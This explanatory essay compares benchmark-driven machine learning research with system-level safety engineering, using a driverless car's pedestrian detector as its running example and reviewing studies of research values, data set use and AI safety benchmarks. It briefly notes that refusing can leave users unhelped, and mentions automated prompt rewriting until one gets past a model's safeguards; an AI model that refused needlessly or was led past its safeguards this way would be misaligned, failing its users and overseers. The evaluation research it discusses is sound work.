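# Research Incentives and System-Level Safety Engineering in Machine Learning

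## What benchmarks measure and what safety engineering requires

In machine learning, programmers make software by training it on examples instead of writing rules. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, a programmer collects many labelled photographs and runs an algorithm that adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. Researchers judge such models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. They share these benchmarks so that they can compare results.

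Safety engineering developed around aircraft, nuclear reactors, railways and medical devices. Safety engineers ask how a whole system, including its operators and surroundings, could hurt someone, and they change the design until that is rare enough to tolerate. The results can be very good. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

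Benchmark research and safety engineering now contribute to the same products. A driverless car contains learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and which may include a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images. Does research organised around benchmarks give the car's safety engineers what they need? If not, what would have to change in the rewards for research, in training and in engineering practice?

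### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, which states what the model must predict; a data set split into training and test parts; a metric; and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Its example is MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The model must name the digit, and the metric is accuracy, the share of test images it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87 percent, and researchers consider the problem solved.

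A benchmark for pedestrian detection works the same way. Suppose its organisers collect 50,000 street photographs and pay people to mark which ones contain a pedestrian. They release 40,000 for training and set 10,000 aside for the test. Research groups may do what they like with the training photographs. On the test photographs, in the simplest metric, each wrong answer costs 1 and each right answer 0, and the score is the average cost:

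R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ a test photograph, yᵢ its correct label, ℓ the loss and n the number of test photographs. A model that mislabels 300 of 10,000 photographs has an empirical error of 0.03.

The score on those 10,000 photographs matters mainly as an estimate of the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average loss over all the photographs that the same source could yield. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the estimate is sound: the test data must be independent of the models, so nobody may train on them; each item must be an independent draw from one unchanging distribution; and there must be enough items. The last condition is easy to check. For 300 errors in 10,000 independent draws, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 3.3 percent.

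The other conditions are harder to meet. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years. An unchanging distribution means that next winter's streets must resemble the streets in the photographs. If they don't, the result is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it encounters in use. In the National Academies committee's medical example, developers train an imaging system on patients at a university hospital, and then a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients installs it. Conditions that were rare in the training data become common, and the error rate rises.

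According to Hardt, benchmarks dependably rank models. A model that beats another on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually beats it on other image collections too, although the scores themselves change from one collection to the next. He warns that even rankings become unstable when a benchmark for language models combines many tasks. A stable ranking is enough for a researcher comparing two learning algorithms, and researchers largely justify a new algorithm by beating the best existing score. A safety engineer working on a self-driving car needs to know the error rate itself, on the streets where the car will drive.

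### The terms and steps of a safety assessment

Safety engineers start with losses, which are outcomes that the people responsible want to prevent, such as death, injury or damage. (In machine learning, "loss" has an unrelated meaning, the quantity that training minimises.) A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in software products, gives the example of a sidewalk delivery robot that goes too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot is in a hazardous state even on an empty sidewalk, although a crash also requires a person in its way.

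Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a rare reactor meltdown and a frequent, moderate car crash can both be high risks. Because no system is free of risk, engineers need a tolerable level, which regulators, companies and the public have to set for each use. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft, for example, may differ between commercial and military service. The committee considers a system safe once its risk falls below the tolerable level. A system-level safety objective states such a limit explicitly, for example as a maximum number of serious injuries per million kilometres for the whole car.

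A system's operational domain is the set of conditions that engineers design it for and in which operators may run it, such as freeways by day in good weather. George Pappas, the University of Pennsylvania engineer who chaired the committee, sees a difference of philosophy between safety engineers and machine learning researchers over this domain. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports him as saying that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given safety performance, whereas machine learning researchers want a model that generalises across all environments.

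The functional safety assessment is the procedure that uses these terms. The National Academies committee divides it into eight steps, which might go as follows for the car with the pedestrian detector.

1. Hazard analysis. Engineers list the hazards and their possible causes. One hazard is that the car approaches an occupied crossing too fast to stop. A missed pedestrian could bring this about, but so could worn brakes, a slow computer or a false speed reading.
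2. Risk assessment. They estimate how likely each hazard is and how bad the outcome would be. Missing a person on the crossing probably ranks far above braking for a pedestrian who is not there, though sudden braking in front of a truck carries a risk of its own.
3. Mitigation. For each risk they choose a safeguard, such as a radar that works when the camera does not, or a lower speed near crossings.
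4. Safety requirements specification. They write down what the system and its parts must achieve, for instance the distance at which the detector must register a pedestrian, and how testers will check it. Many industries also assign a safety integrity level, from 1 for the least critical functions (traffic lights could be an example) to 4 for functions such as the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft.
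5. Design and development. Teams build the system to those requirements. The specification of a learned component is in effect its training examples, so the designers have to state how much data it needs and how varied the data must be.
6. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the engineers built the system correctly, to its specification. Validation checks that they built the right system, one fit for its safety purpose. The team may set out the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
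7. Maintenance and monitoring. After launch the operator watches for degradation and surprises. If a new kind of scooter appears on the streets and the detector does not recognise its riders, the team collects data, retrains the detector and checks it again.
8. Certification and documentation. The company obtains whatever certificates its regulator demands and records every change to the system, including maintenance.

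The engineers don't use anything like a benchmark score until step 4. By then they have decided which errors matter and under what conditions, and a score is useful to them only to the extent that it reflects those errors.

### Why safety belongs to the system

*Safety* states that software cannot be unsafe by itself, and the same is true of a learned model. Harm arises when the output physically moves something or when a person acts on it, such as a physician who follows a program's suggestion of an unsafe radiation dose.

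An accident can therefore also happen when every component meets its specification. Suppose the detector must find pedestrians at 40 metres, the computer must apply the brakes within half a second, and the brakes must slow the car by 7 metres per second every second on a dry road and by 4 on a wet one. All three always meet these requirements. At 60 km/h the car covers 8.3 metres in that half second and then needs 19.8 metres to stop on a dry road, about 28 in all, so it stops before reaching the pedestrian. On a wet road the braking distance grows to 34.7 metres and the total to 43, so the car reaches the pedestrian at roughly 18 km/h.

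No part failed, but somebody had chosen 40 metres with a dry road in mind, and a more accurate detector would not have helped. All three components would pass verification because each meets its specification, but validation on a wet road would expose the mistake. The textbook chapter lists three common causes of such accidents: components interact unexpectedly, designers make a false assumption about the world, or an operator runs the system outside the situation its designers specified. The car industry's ISO 21448 standard addresses part of this problem by covering systems that work as intended but meet situations they cannot handle.

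Improving a component can even make an accident worse. *Safety* borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson about a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure makes the system safer, even with thinner, less reliable walls. The equivalent for the car might be a speed limit near crossings, which protects people even when the detector misses them.

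### Testing the learner and testing the application

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two purposes of evaluation. Learner-centric evaluation tests a trained model, usually on held-out data, to find out whether one learning method works better than another. Application-centric evaluation helps predict what will happen when the model operates with a particular set of people and machines. The National Academies committee adopted this distinction and made it more concrete by describing application-centric evaluation as testing the integrated system in the setting where people will use it.

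Benchmarks are learner-centric, which is a problem only when someone treats the score as a measure of fitness for use. Hutchinson and colleagues identified six assumptions behind that step, and each one discards something, as a car's pedestrian detector illustrates. The first is that only consequences count, which leaves out how the developers obtained their photographs. The second is that evaluation needs only inputs, predictions and correct answers, which leaves out the brakes, the passenger and the other drivers. The third is that the input no longer matters once the model has made its prediction, so the score cannot distinguish a missed pedestrian on the sidewalk from one who is crossing the road. The other three are that all effects fit on a single numerical scale that evaluators may average, that all errors are equally bad, and that the test photographs represent the streets where the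 car will drive. Few people would defend all six, but even careful evaluators tend to give up one and keep the others. For example, a test under changed weather may still count every error the same.

The committee also sorts tests by how far conditions differ from those expected. Reliability is the ability to perform well under controlled and expected conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when conditions are somewhat off, and resilience is the ability to perform or recover when something unforeseen happens. (*Safety* uses "reliability" more broadly, for how often a component does what its specification requires, and treats robustness as part of it.) Combining the two distinctions gives six questions about the pedestrian detector.

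| | Learner-centric: the detector by itself | Application-centric: the car on its streets |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often does it err on photographs like those in its training data? | How often does the car endanger a pedestrian on an ordinary day? |
| Robustness | How much does the error rate rise with blur or poor light? | Does the car still stop in time with rain on the lens and a wet road? |
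| Resilience | Does it raise an alarm at a kind of object it has never met? | Does the car come to a safe stop when something happens that nobody planned for? |

The committee judges that machine learning researchers have worked mainly on the reliability of the learner and have recently paid more attention to its robustness. They have mostly not addressed resilience, and application-centric evaluation is "largely a green field".

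### The National Academies report and its limits

That judgement is part of the committee's central claim, that machine learning research has focused "almost entirely on the performance of ML components in isolation". The committee argues that making learned components meet safety requirements would take changes in research, training and engineering practice. To illustrate the gap, it compares 97 percent accuracy on ImageNet with a tolerated failure rate of one in a billion. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher on the committee, told Frueh that his field generally looks at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case where the risk is high.

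The National Academies are private institutions that advise the United States on science and technology. They appointed eleven people to the committee, one of whom resigned in July 2024. Of the ten who finished the work, eight were at universities, one at IBM and one at Microsoft. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid for the study, and independent reviewers commented on the draft. *Using Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Applications*, the National Academies' public description of the project, allowed the committee to offer findings and conclusions but no recommendations.

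The central claim seems to rest mainly on the committee members' own expertise and on briefings from researchers and safety professionals. "Almost entirely" is strong, and the committee qualifies it slightly by praising the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a project that scores language models on robustness, fairness and speed as well as accuracy. But that project still tests models by themselves, so it does not refute the claim. The committee still wants researchers to use benchmarks. One of its ten research gaps is a shortage of public data sets for safety-critical tasks, and it wants each new data set to divide the task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be.

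The scope is narrower than the title might suggest. The committee describes knowledge and practice as of the end of 2024 and expected new methods and problems to appear after publication. It defines safety as protection from physical harm to people, property and the environment, which leaves out privacy, unfair decisions and financial damage. It did not focus on purely digital systems such as chatbots, though it acknowledges that their failure or misuse can hurt people too. Extending its claim to general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks their developers never specified, therefore requires a separate argument.

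The committee also set aside security and a full treatment of the human role. The second omission is awkward because the committee acknowledges that a system's safety depends on its developers and operators. A driver who must take over from the car within seconds is as much a part of the system as the detector.

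## Why machine learning research favours benchmark scores

The National Academies committee relied largely on its members' own experience when it claimed that machine learning research concentrates on components in isolation. Other researchers have counted the values expressed in machine learning papers and the data sets used in them, and their results mostly support the claim. This focus can arise even when researchers care a great deal about safety, because they still need to publish, and a better benchmark score is usually the easiest way to do so.

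### What a score is worth

Suppose two researchers both want cars to stop hitting pedestrians. The first works on the detector. She downloads a public set of street photographs, trains a new model and scores it on the test photographs, which might take a few weeks. The best published detector might mislabel 3 percent of them and hers 2.7 percent. Her result is a single number that a reviewer can compare with earlier results in a minute, and another group can repeat the experiment with the same photographs.

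The second researcher studies how a whole car behaves near crossings. He needs the car or a good simulator, months of driving, and logs from a manufacturer that may not let him publish them. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) mentions self-driving logs and medical records as data that only a few universities and companies may be able to obtain. His result is about one car with particular brakes and software. He has no earlier number to compare it with, and a reviewer who doubts it cannot rerun the test.

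A researcher who works on benchmark scores will probably publish sooner and more often than one who works on system-level safety. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and employers judge them partly by whether the most prestigious ones, such as NeurIPS and ICML, accept their papers. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) points out that authors write to win over reviewers, and that some reviewers consider a "state-of-the-art" result, meaning a better score than any earlier system's, to be necessary. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper for ICML, argues that reviewers short of time give too much weight to signals they can check easily, such as benchmark performance. Unrelated mistakes by different reviewers would partly cancel out, but when reviewers all take the same shortcut, a paper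 without a good score tends to do badly with all of them.

Koch and colleagues describe benchmark performance as a form of scientific capital, which researchers seek and others use to rank them. Funders like scores too, because a non-specialist programme manager can see whether a number has gone up. Companies also use scores as advertising. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt observes that chief executives recite to shareholders their models' results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Customers may take a high score on an established benchmark as a sign that the model will do equally well at work.

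Even companies with plenty of private data publish results on public data, because a score on private data would mean little to outsiders, who could neither check it nor compare it with their own. According to *Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021), 78.3 percent of the papers it examined from Facebook, Google and Microsoft reported results on open data sets.

The same rewards make unusual work risky. In *Position*, another opinion paper for ICML, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) describes a demonstrated gain in score as the accepted unit of evidence in benchmark research. An established method has had years of tuning, and the inventor of a new one must redo much of that work to reach a comparable score. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of machine translation. Researchers had tried neural networks for it by 1997, but statistical methods led the benchmarks for many years, until computing power, data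 and training methods had improved enough. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson on the result: "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

Safety work on a component can face a worse version of this problem. A translation method that works will eventually raise the translation score. But training the pedestrian detector to raise an alarm at kinds of objects that were not in its training data may leave its score on ordinary photographs unchanged, or lower it slightly because of false alarms.

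### From government programmes to leaderboards

Hardt traces the first benchmarks to the late 1950s, but they became popular only in the late 1980s. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) reconstruct this history from archives, interviews and computational analyses. Until about 1987, AI researchers had large government grants, little oversight and many competing theories of how to make a machine think. They judged each other's work as most scientists do, through peer review and gradual consensus, which Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation. It did not work well in AI. Rival camps failed to settle their disputes, projects fell short of the early hype, and funders withdrew.

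According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency and one of the main funders, responded in the late 1980s with the Common Task Framework, which replaced grand claims about intelligence with concrete learning problems. It worked much like a modern benchmark, with shared data, a held-out test set and automatic scoring. Participants no longer had to agree on what intelligence is. DARPA could see what its funding had achieved, and a newcomer with a good method could beat a famous laboratory.

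Koch and Peterson call benchmark scoring "formal evaluation" and compare it to clinical trials. Formal evaluation singles out one or a few values, and they give accuracy and safety as examples, so it does not exclude safety in principle. The US government wanted measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest, and predictive accuracy on example data became the common measure.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, became dominant after such a network won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Companies competed fiercely to classify images, even to distinguish breeds of spaniel. Hardt reports that CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset than ImageNet with tiny pictures in ten classes, appears in more than 15,000 papers. Koch and Peterson argue that large technology firms then began to replace government as the main outside influence on the field, because they could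 pay for the data and computers that deep learning needs. Among the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, the share with at least one author from a company rose from 24 percent in 2008–09 to 55 percent in 2018–19.

Language models have brought new leaderboards, but the method has changed little. Lotfi and colleagues write that the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by mid-2026, with the best models scoring close to the maximum, and that researchers normally respond by building another benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) raises a different concern, that the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems have a conflict of interest because they also build the systems and profit from their adoption.

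### Counting values and data sets

Birhane and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure what the field values. They hand-labelled more than 3,500 sentences from the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, noting every property that each paper's authors presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 papers, generalisation in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no societal need, and only four rigorously explained how the work would serve one. Ninety-eight mentioned no possible negative effect, one mentioned such effects in passing, and one discussed them.

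How those papers defined performance matters even more to a safety engineer. They consistently averaged correctness over individual predictions, weighting each equally, and Birhane and colleagues found no discussion of alternatives. Equal weighting assumes that all errors are equally bad, which is one of the six assumptions that Hutchinson and colleagues identified.

The sample consists of highly cited papers, which are not typical. Conference papers are also short, so some authors may have considered harm but left it out. The labelling required judgement too. Pairs of annotators agreed on values 87 percent of the time, but their agreement was only moderate (0.45) after correcting for chance. They agreed more on societal needs and negative effects, and a result of 98 out of 100 is too lopsided to be explained by labelling.

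It is also dated, since the newest of those papers is from 2019. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used software to extend the count to 226,600 abstracts from 86 publication venues, though their data end in 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and built word lists to recognise ten values. The lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false detections and has a maximum of 1. Computer vision researchers again stressed performance, generalisability and novelty.

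Safety is not among the ten values, which Jiang and colleagues chose from the popular values they saw in 100 sampled abstracts. It was therefore probably rare in those abstracts, but their software could not count it, so the study cannot show whether it became more common. Birhane and colleagues had also warned that keyword methods skew towards values that are easy to spot. The newer study is therefore much better evidence for the finding about performance than for any claim that safety is neglected.

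Koch and colleagues measured something less subjective, the data sets that researchers actually use. They analysed 49,008 uses of 2,063 data sets from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers, and grouped them into 133 tasks such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

G = [n / (n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

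Here n is the number of data sets, xᵢ is the number of uses of data set i, and x̄ is the average number of uses. G is 0 if researchers use all the data sets equally and 1 if they use only one. The factor in square brackets corrects a bias in small samples. For example, G is 0.60 for five data sets with 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 uses.

That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, though the rise was smaller in language processing. Data sets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

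Researchers also relied heavily on data sets made for other tasks, which accounted for at least 71.9 percent of data set use in more than half of the computer vision tasks. This borrowing may matter more for safety than the concentration on a few data sets, because the data were collected to answer a different question. Koch and colleagues do not condemn either practice. Researchers need shared benchmarks to compare methods, and sharing data between tasks has helped methods spread.

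Narrower counts are consistent with this. According to *DataFinder* (2023), nearly half of the robotics papers in its collection used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving in and around one German city. *LAND* (2026) covers ten years of neuromorphic research, which takes its designs from the nervous system, and found that the median paper cited almost exactly one data set. Testing on a single data set usually reveals little about how a model behaves in other conditions, which a safety engineer has to know.

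Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows one very productive crop. They mean that research on ever-larger deep learning models displaced other approaches that researchers were still exploring in the 2000s. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a feedback loop in the same history. Deep learning models were the most accurate, so they scored best on benchmarks. Because the models are opaque, researchers found it harder to judge them by anything except benchmarks, which made benchmarks even more important.

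The main safety problem with this monoculture is probably that its models are opaque. When a detector misses a pedestrian, an engineer wants to know why, but leaderboards gave approaches no credit for making that easier to find out. Koch and Peterson also attribute the monoculture to cheap computing, large data sets and the strategies of technology firms, all of which would have favoured large models even without benchmarks.

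### The case for benchmarks

Hardt accepts nearly every criticism of benchmarks, including that they narrow research, invite gaming and serve large companies. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", but argues that they worked anyway and that researchers have begun to understand why. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes benchmarks as the only mechanism that moderates a field in which people otherwise try whatever they like. Without them, the field might return to the unresolved quarrels of the 1970s.

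The best evidence for this defence is that model rankings stayed stable despite years of competition on public test sets. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the important model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. The design that won on ImageNet was therefore also a good choice for quite different images.

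Hardt is less confident in benchmarks for language models. Developers train these models on much of the internet, so one may beat another only because its training data included more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, to even out their preparation for the test.

Combining many tasks in one ranking is harder. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and the organisers rank models by their average position. A wins with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then enter, losing to both A and B on the first two tasks but finishing between them on the third. A drops to fourth on the third task and its average becomes 2.0, so B now wins, although neither model has changed. Hardt's evidence for stable rankings comes mainly from image classification, and he does not claim that it carries over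 to multi-task leaderboards.

Some critics accept much of this. Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because the field let outsiders set its goals. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that shared data, shared code and open competition let researchers build on each other's work with little coordination. They do not dispute successes such as GPT-4 and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but they question how much credit benchmarks deserve.

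Lotfi and colleagues object that the competition selected among ideas that other people had kept working on. Neural networks survived two periods of withdrawn funding because a few researchers persisted with them while benchmarks favoured other methods. If everyone follows the leaderboard, the next generation may have fewer ideas to choose from. This is plausible but, as they concede, difficult to test, since nobody can observe an invention that never happened. Their examples, such as neural translation, all eventually succeeded, so they are better evidence of delay than of permanent loss.

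Lotfi and colleagues also doubt that success on capability predicts success on safety. They argue that whether a photograph contains a bird is a fact that does not depend on the evaluator, whereas people have to work out together what counts as safe or aligned with human values. This seems too strong for physical systems, since whether a car hit someone is equally a matter of fact. People do have to agree on how many injuries to tolerate, but once they have, the remaining obstacle is that injuries are rare and depend on the whole car, so researchers cannot count them using a test set of photographs. Hardt's evidence does not address this obstacle because it concerns how models rank by accuracy.

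### Should integration be left to the engineers?

Another defence of benchmark research is that, although it reveals little about whole systems, it doesn't need to, because machine learning researchers improve components and engineers in each industry make safe products out of them. The engineers at a car company know its brakes, roads and regulator, which a university researcher usually doesn't. Similarly, steelmakers supply bridge builders without designing bridges, and they aren't criticised for neglecting bridge safety.

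Better components can make a system safer. In the earlier example, the car needed about 43 metres to stop on a wet road, but its detector only had to detect pedestrians from 40 metres away. A detector that reliably detected them from 45 metres would have prevented the collision, while a more accurate one with the same range would not have.

The division of labour therefore works only if component research measures the properties that integrators need to know. Steelmakers measure strength and low-temperature toughness because bridge builders ask for these measurements and standards require them. For a pedestrian detector, the equivalent properties would include the range at which it detects a person, how much worse it performs in rain, and whether it gives any warning when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers can measure all of these without a car, so the defence would be good if they routinely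 did so. The influential papers that Birhane and colleagues studied reported average correctness instead.

Integrators do not always do the testing that researchers leave out. Koch and colleagues report that practitioners in industry increasingly use benchmarks to judge whether an algorithm is suitable and robust enough for live use. The researcher then expects the engineer to check the detector on real streets, but the engineer assumes that the benchmark has more or less covered this.

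If the division of labour worked well, one would at least expect engineers to publish research on the safety of systems with learned components. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than they were examining the consequences. For *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, they searched conferences and journals on safety, software engineering and machine learning from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant papers. Thirty-eight used machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems, 36 examined the safety of systems that contained it, and 74 used it as a tool for safety analysis, with some papers in more than one group.

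To the researchers' surprise, machine learning venues and safety venues had published almost equal numbers of papers on the safety of systems with learned components. By their breakdown, the machine learning venues had published slightly more, 19 against 15. This is evidence against the idea that only one of the two communities cares about safety. But 19 papers in six years is very few compared with the thousands that the large machine learning conferences published in that time.

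Askarpour and colleagues then checked two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport, where integrators publish. Both had plenty of papers that applied machine learning, but over six years they found no papers at one conference on the safety of vehicles with learned components, and only a couple at the other. They searched these two conferences more broadly because they assumed that any use of machine learning in a vehicle is relevant to safety. The broader search inflates the contrast, but it does not explain why there were almost no safety papers.

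These figures are also old, and Askarpour and colleagues saw safety papers increase in 2020. Publications are an imperfect guide because car makers may do a great deal of safety work that they keep confidential. That work can make a particular car safer, but the researcher with the public photographs won't learn from it that the engineers needed five more metres of range, so her next paper will probably report another gain in accuracy.

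## Judging what a benchmark score shows about safety

Suppliers will keep quoting benchmark scores to safety engineers. Suppose a supplier offers a car maker a pedestrian detector that scored 97 percent on a public benchmark. Before including that score in a safety case, the car maker's engineers should be able to answer six questions.

1. What property does the supplier claim? "Accurate" is too vague to check. The car maker needs a detector that finds anyone on a crossing from 45 metres away.
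2. What did the test measure? It measured accuracy, and the benchmark may not even record how far away each pedestrian was.
3. On which inputs? Perhaps 200 of the 10,000 test photographs show wet streets at night. The detector got 24 of those wrong, or 12 percent, and 276 of the other 9,800.
4. How often do those inputs occur in use? If a fifth of the scenes that the car meets are wet streets at night, the same detector will err on about 4.7 percent of scenes instead of 3.
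5. How severe is a failure? Missing a pedestrian on the crossing is far worse than missing one on the sidewalk, but the score counts each as one error.
6. Could a model earn the score without the property? If 97 percent of the photographs contain no pedestrian, a program that always answers "no pedestrian" also scores 97 percent.

Several of these questions concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. For a photograph benchmark, an engineer can answer most of them by looking through the data and counting. They are harder to answer for general-purpose models, because the claimed property may be as broad as "safety". Most recent research on validity concerns those models.

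### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks that test AI models for harmful behaviour. In a typical benchmark, testers send a language model a list of harmful requests and count how many it refuses.

Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 170 (81 percent) covered only risks that the designers knew about and had defined in advance. Another 33 tested for new forms of an expected risk, for example by automatically rewriting prompts until one got past the model's safeguards. Five dealt with problems that machine learning researchers know well but seldom treat as safety problems, such as distribution shift. Only two could reveal behaviour that nobody had foreseen. A good score on most of these benchmarks therefore supports a claim about only the listed risks. Only 72 of the 210 came with a statement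 of what they leave out.

The scoring was usually crude. For 79 percent of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass rate. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those had levels justified by research, industry standards or usage policies. Scores from the five-sixths without severity levels don't show whether the failures were insults or instructions for a weapon. Also, 143 benchmarks tested a single exchange, although real users rephrase a request or lead up to it over a long conversation.

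One researcher classified the benchmarks and a second checked the results. Deciding whether a risk is "known" takes some judgement, and Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. But the researchers would have had to misclassify a great many benchmarks to change the overall finding.

### From a refusal rate to a frequency of harmful answers

To show why the frequency of each kind of request matters, Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

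calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of test prompts in a category that the model refused. It comes from AIR 2024, a benchmark whose risk categories are based on government regulations and company policies. The prevalence is the share of real queries that belong to that category, and it comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, refused 97.8 percent of the self-harm prompts and failed on 2.2 percent. Self-harm accounts for 0.05 percent of real queries. Multiplying the failure rate by the prevalence gives 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or one harmful answer in about 91,000 queries.

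| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | About one query in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 91,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.000069 | 14,600 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 830 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 87 |

The failure rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by a factor of nine, but the calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of about a thousand.

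The last two rows use refusal rates from the paper's appendix. The summary table in the main text swaps these two categories' refusal rates and results but not their prevalences, so its rows contradict the formula. With that table's refusal rates, the formula would give about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, but the table lists 0.0115 and 0.0012. Anyone relying on it would conclude that the model produces violent content about ten times as often as sexual content, when the reverse is true.

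Even with the right numbers, the formula leaves out severity, so self-harm ranks last although a single bad answer could contribute to a death. The formula is also accurate only if the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, but a language model wrote most of the AIR 2024 prompts, and the tested model may refuse real requests more or less often. Every answer except a clear refusal counts as a failure, even an ambiguous one. WildChat's users may also differ from those of another product, such as a homework app.

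Refusing is not always safe either, since a bare refusal does not help a teenager who mentions self-harm. Yu and colleagues therefore graded the quality of the answers in their own small benchmark on the mental health of American adolescents. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard 12.5 percent of the time. Two products with the same failure rate can still expose very different numbers of people to harm. Yu and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT has 59 percent of the relevant users and Claude 3 percent, which would mean about 46,200 poor interactions a month for ChatGPT and 2,300 for Claude. These figures are illustrative, since they depend on an assumed number of conversations per user and on an automatic grader that agreed exactly with an expert on only 77 percent of 30 sampled answers.

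They also try to include severity, using the example of a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text. They multiply the yearly queries on a platform with 1,000 daily users (3.65 million) by the share that try to trick the model (1 percent), GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on requests for copyrighted text (0.6 percent), the share of copyright complaints that reach a court (0.2 percent) and a typical damages award ($31,591). The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

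The paper acknowledges that its inputs are rough, but its last number has a separate problem. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives too little weight to rare, enormous awards, and an expected loss requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread the paper gives, the ordinary average is roughly 13 times higher. Injury estimates made this way can have the same error, because a few terrible accidents can make up most of the total.

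### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A model can also improve its safety score by becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the title word as presenting such improvements as progress on safety, and they measure which benchmarks make this possible.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, gave them the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, so they used it as a capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

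ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If two benchmarks rank four models the same way except for swapping the top two, ρ is 0.8.

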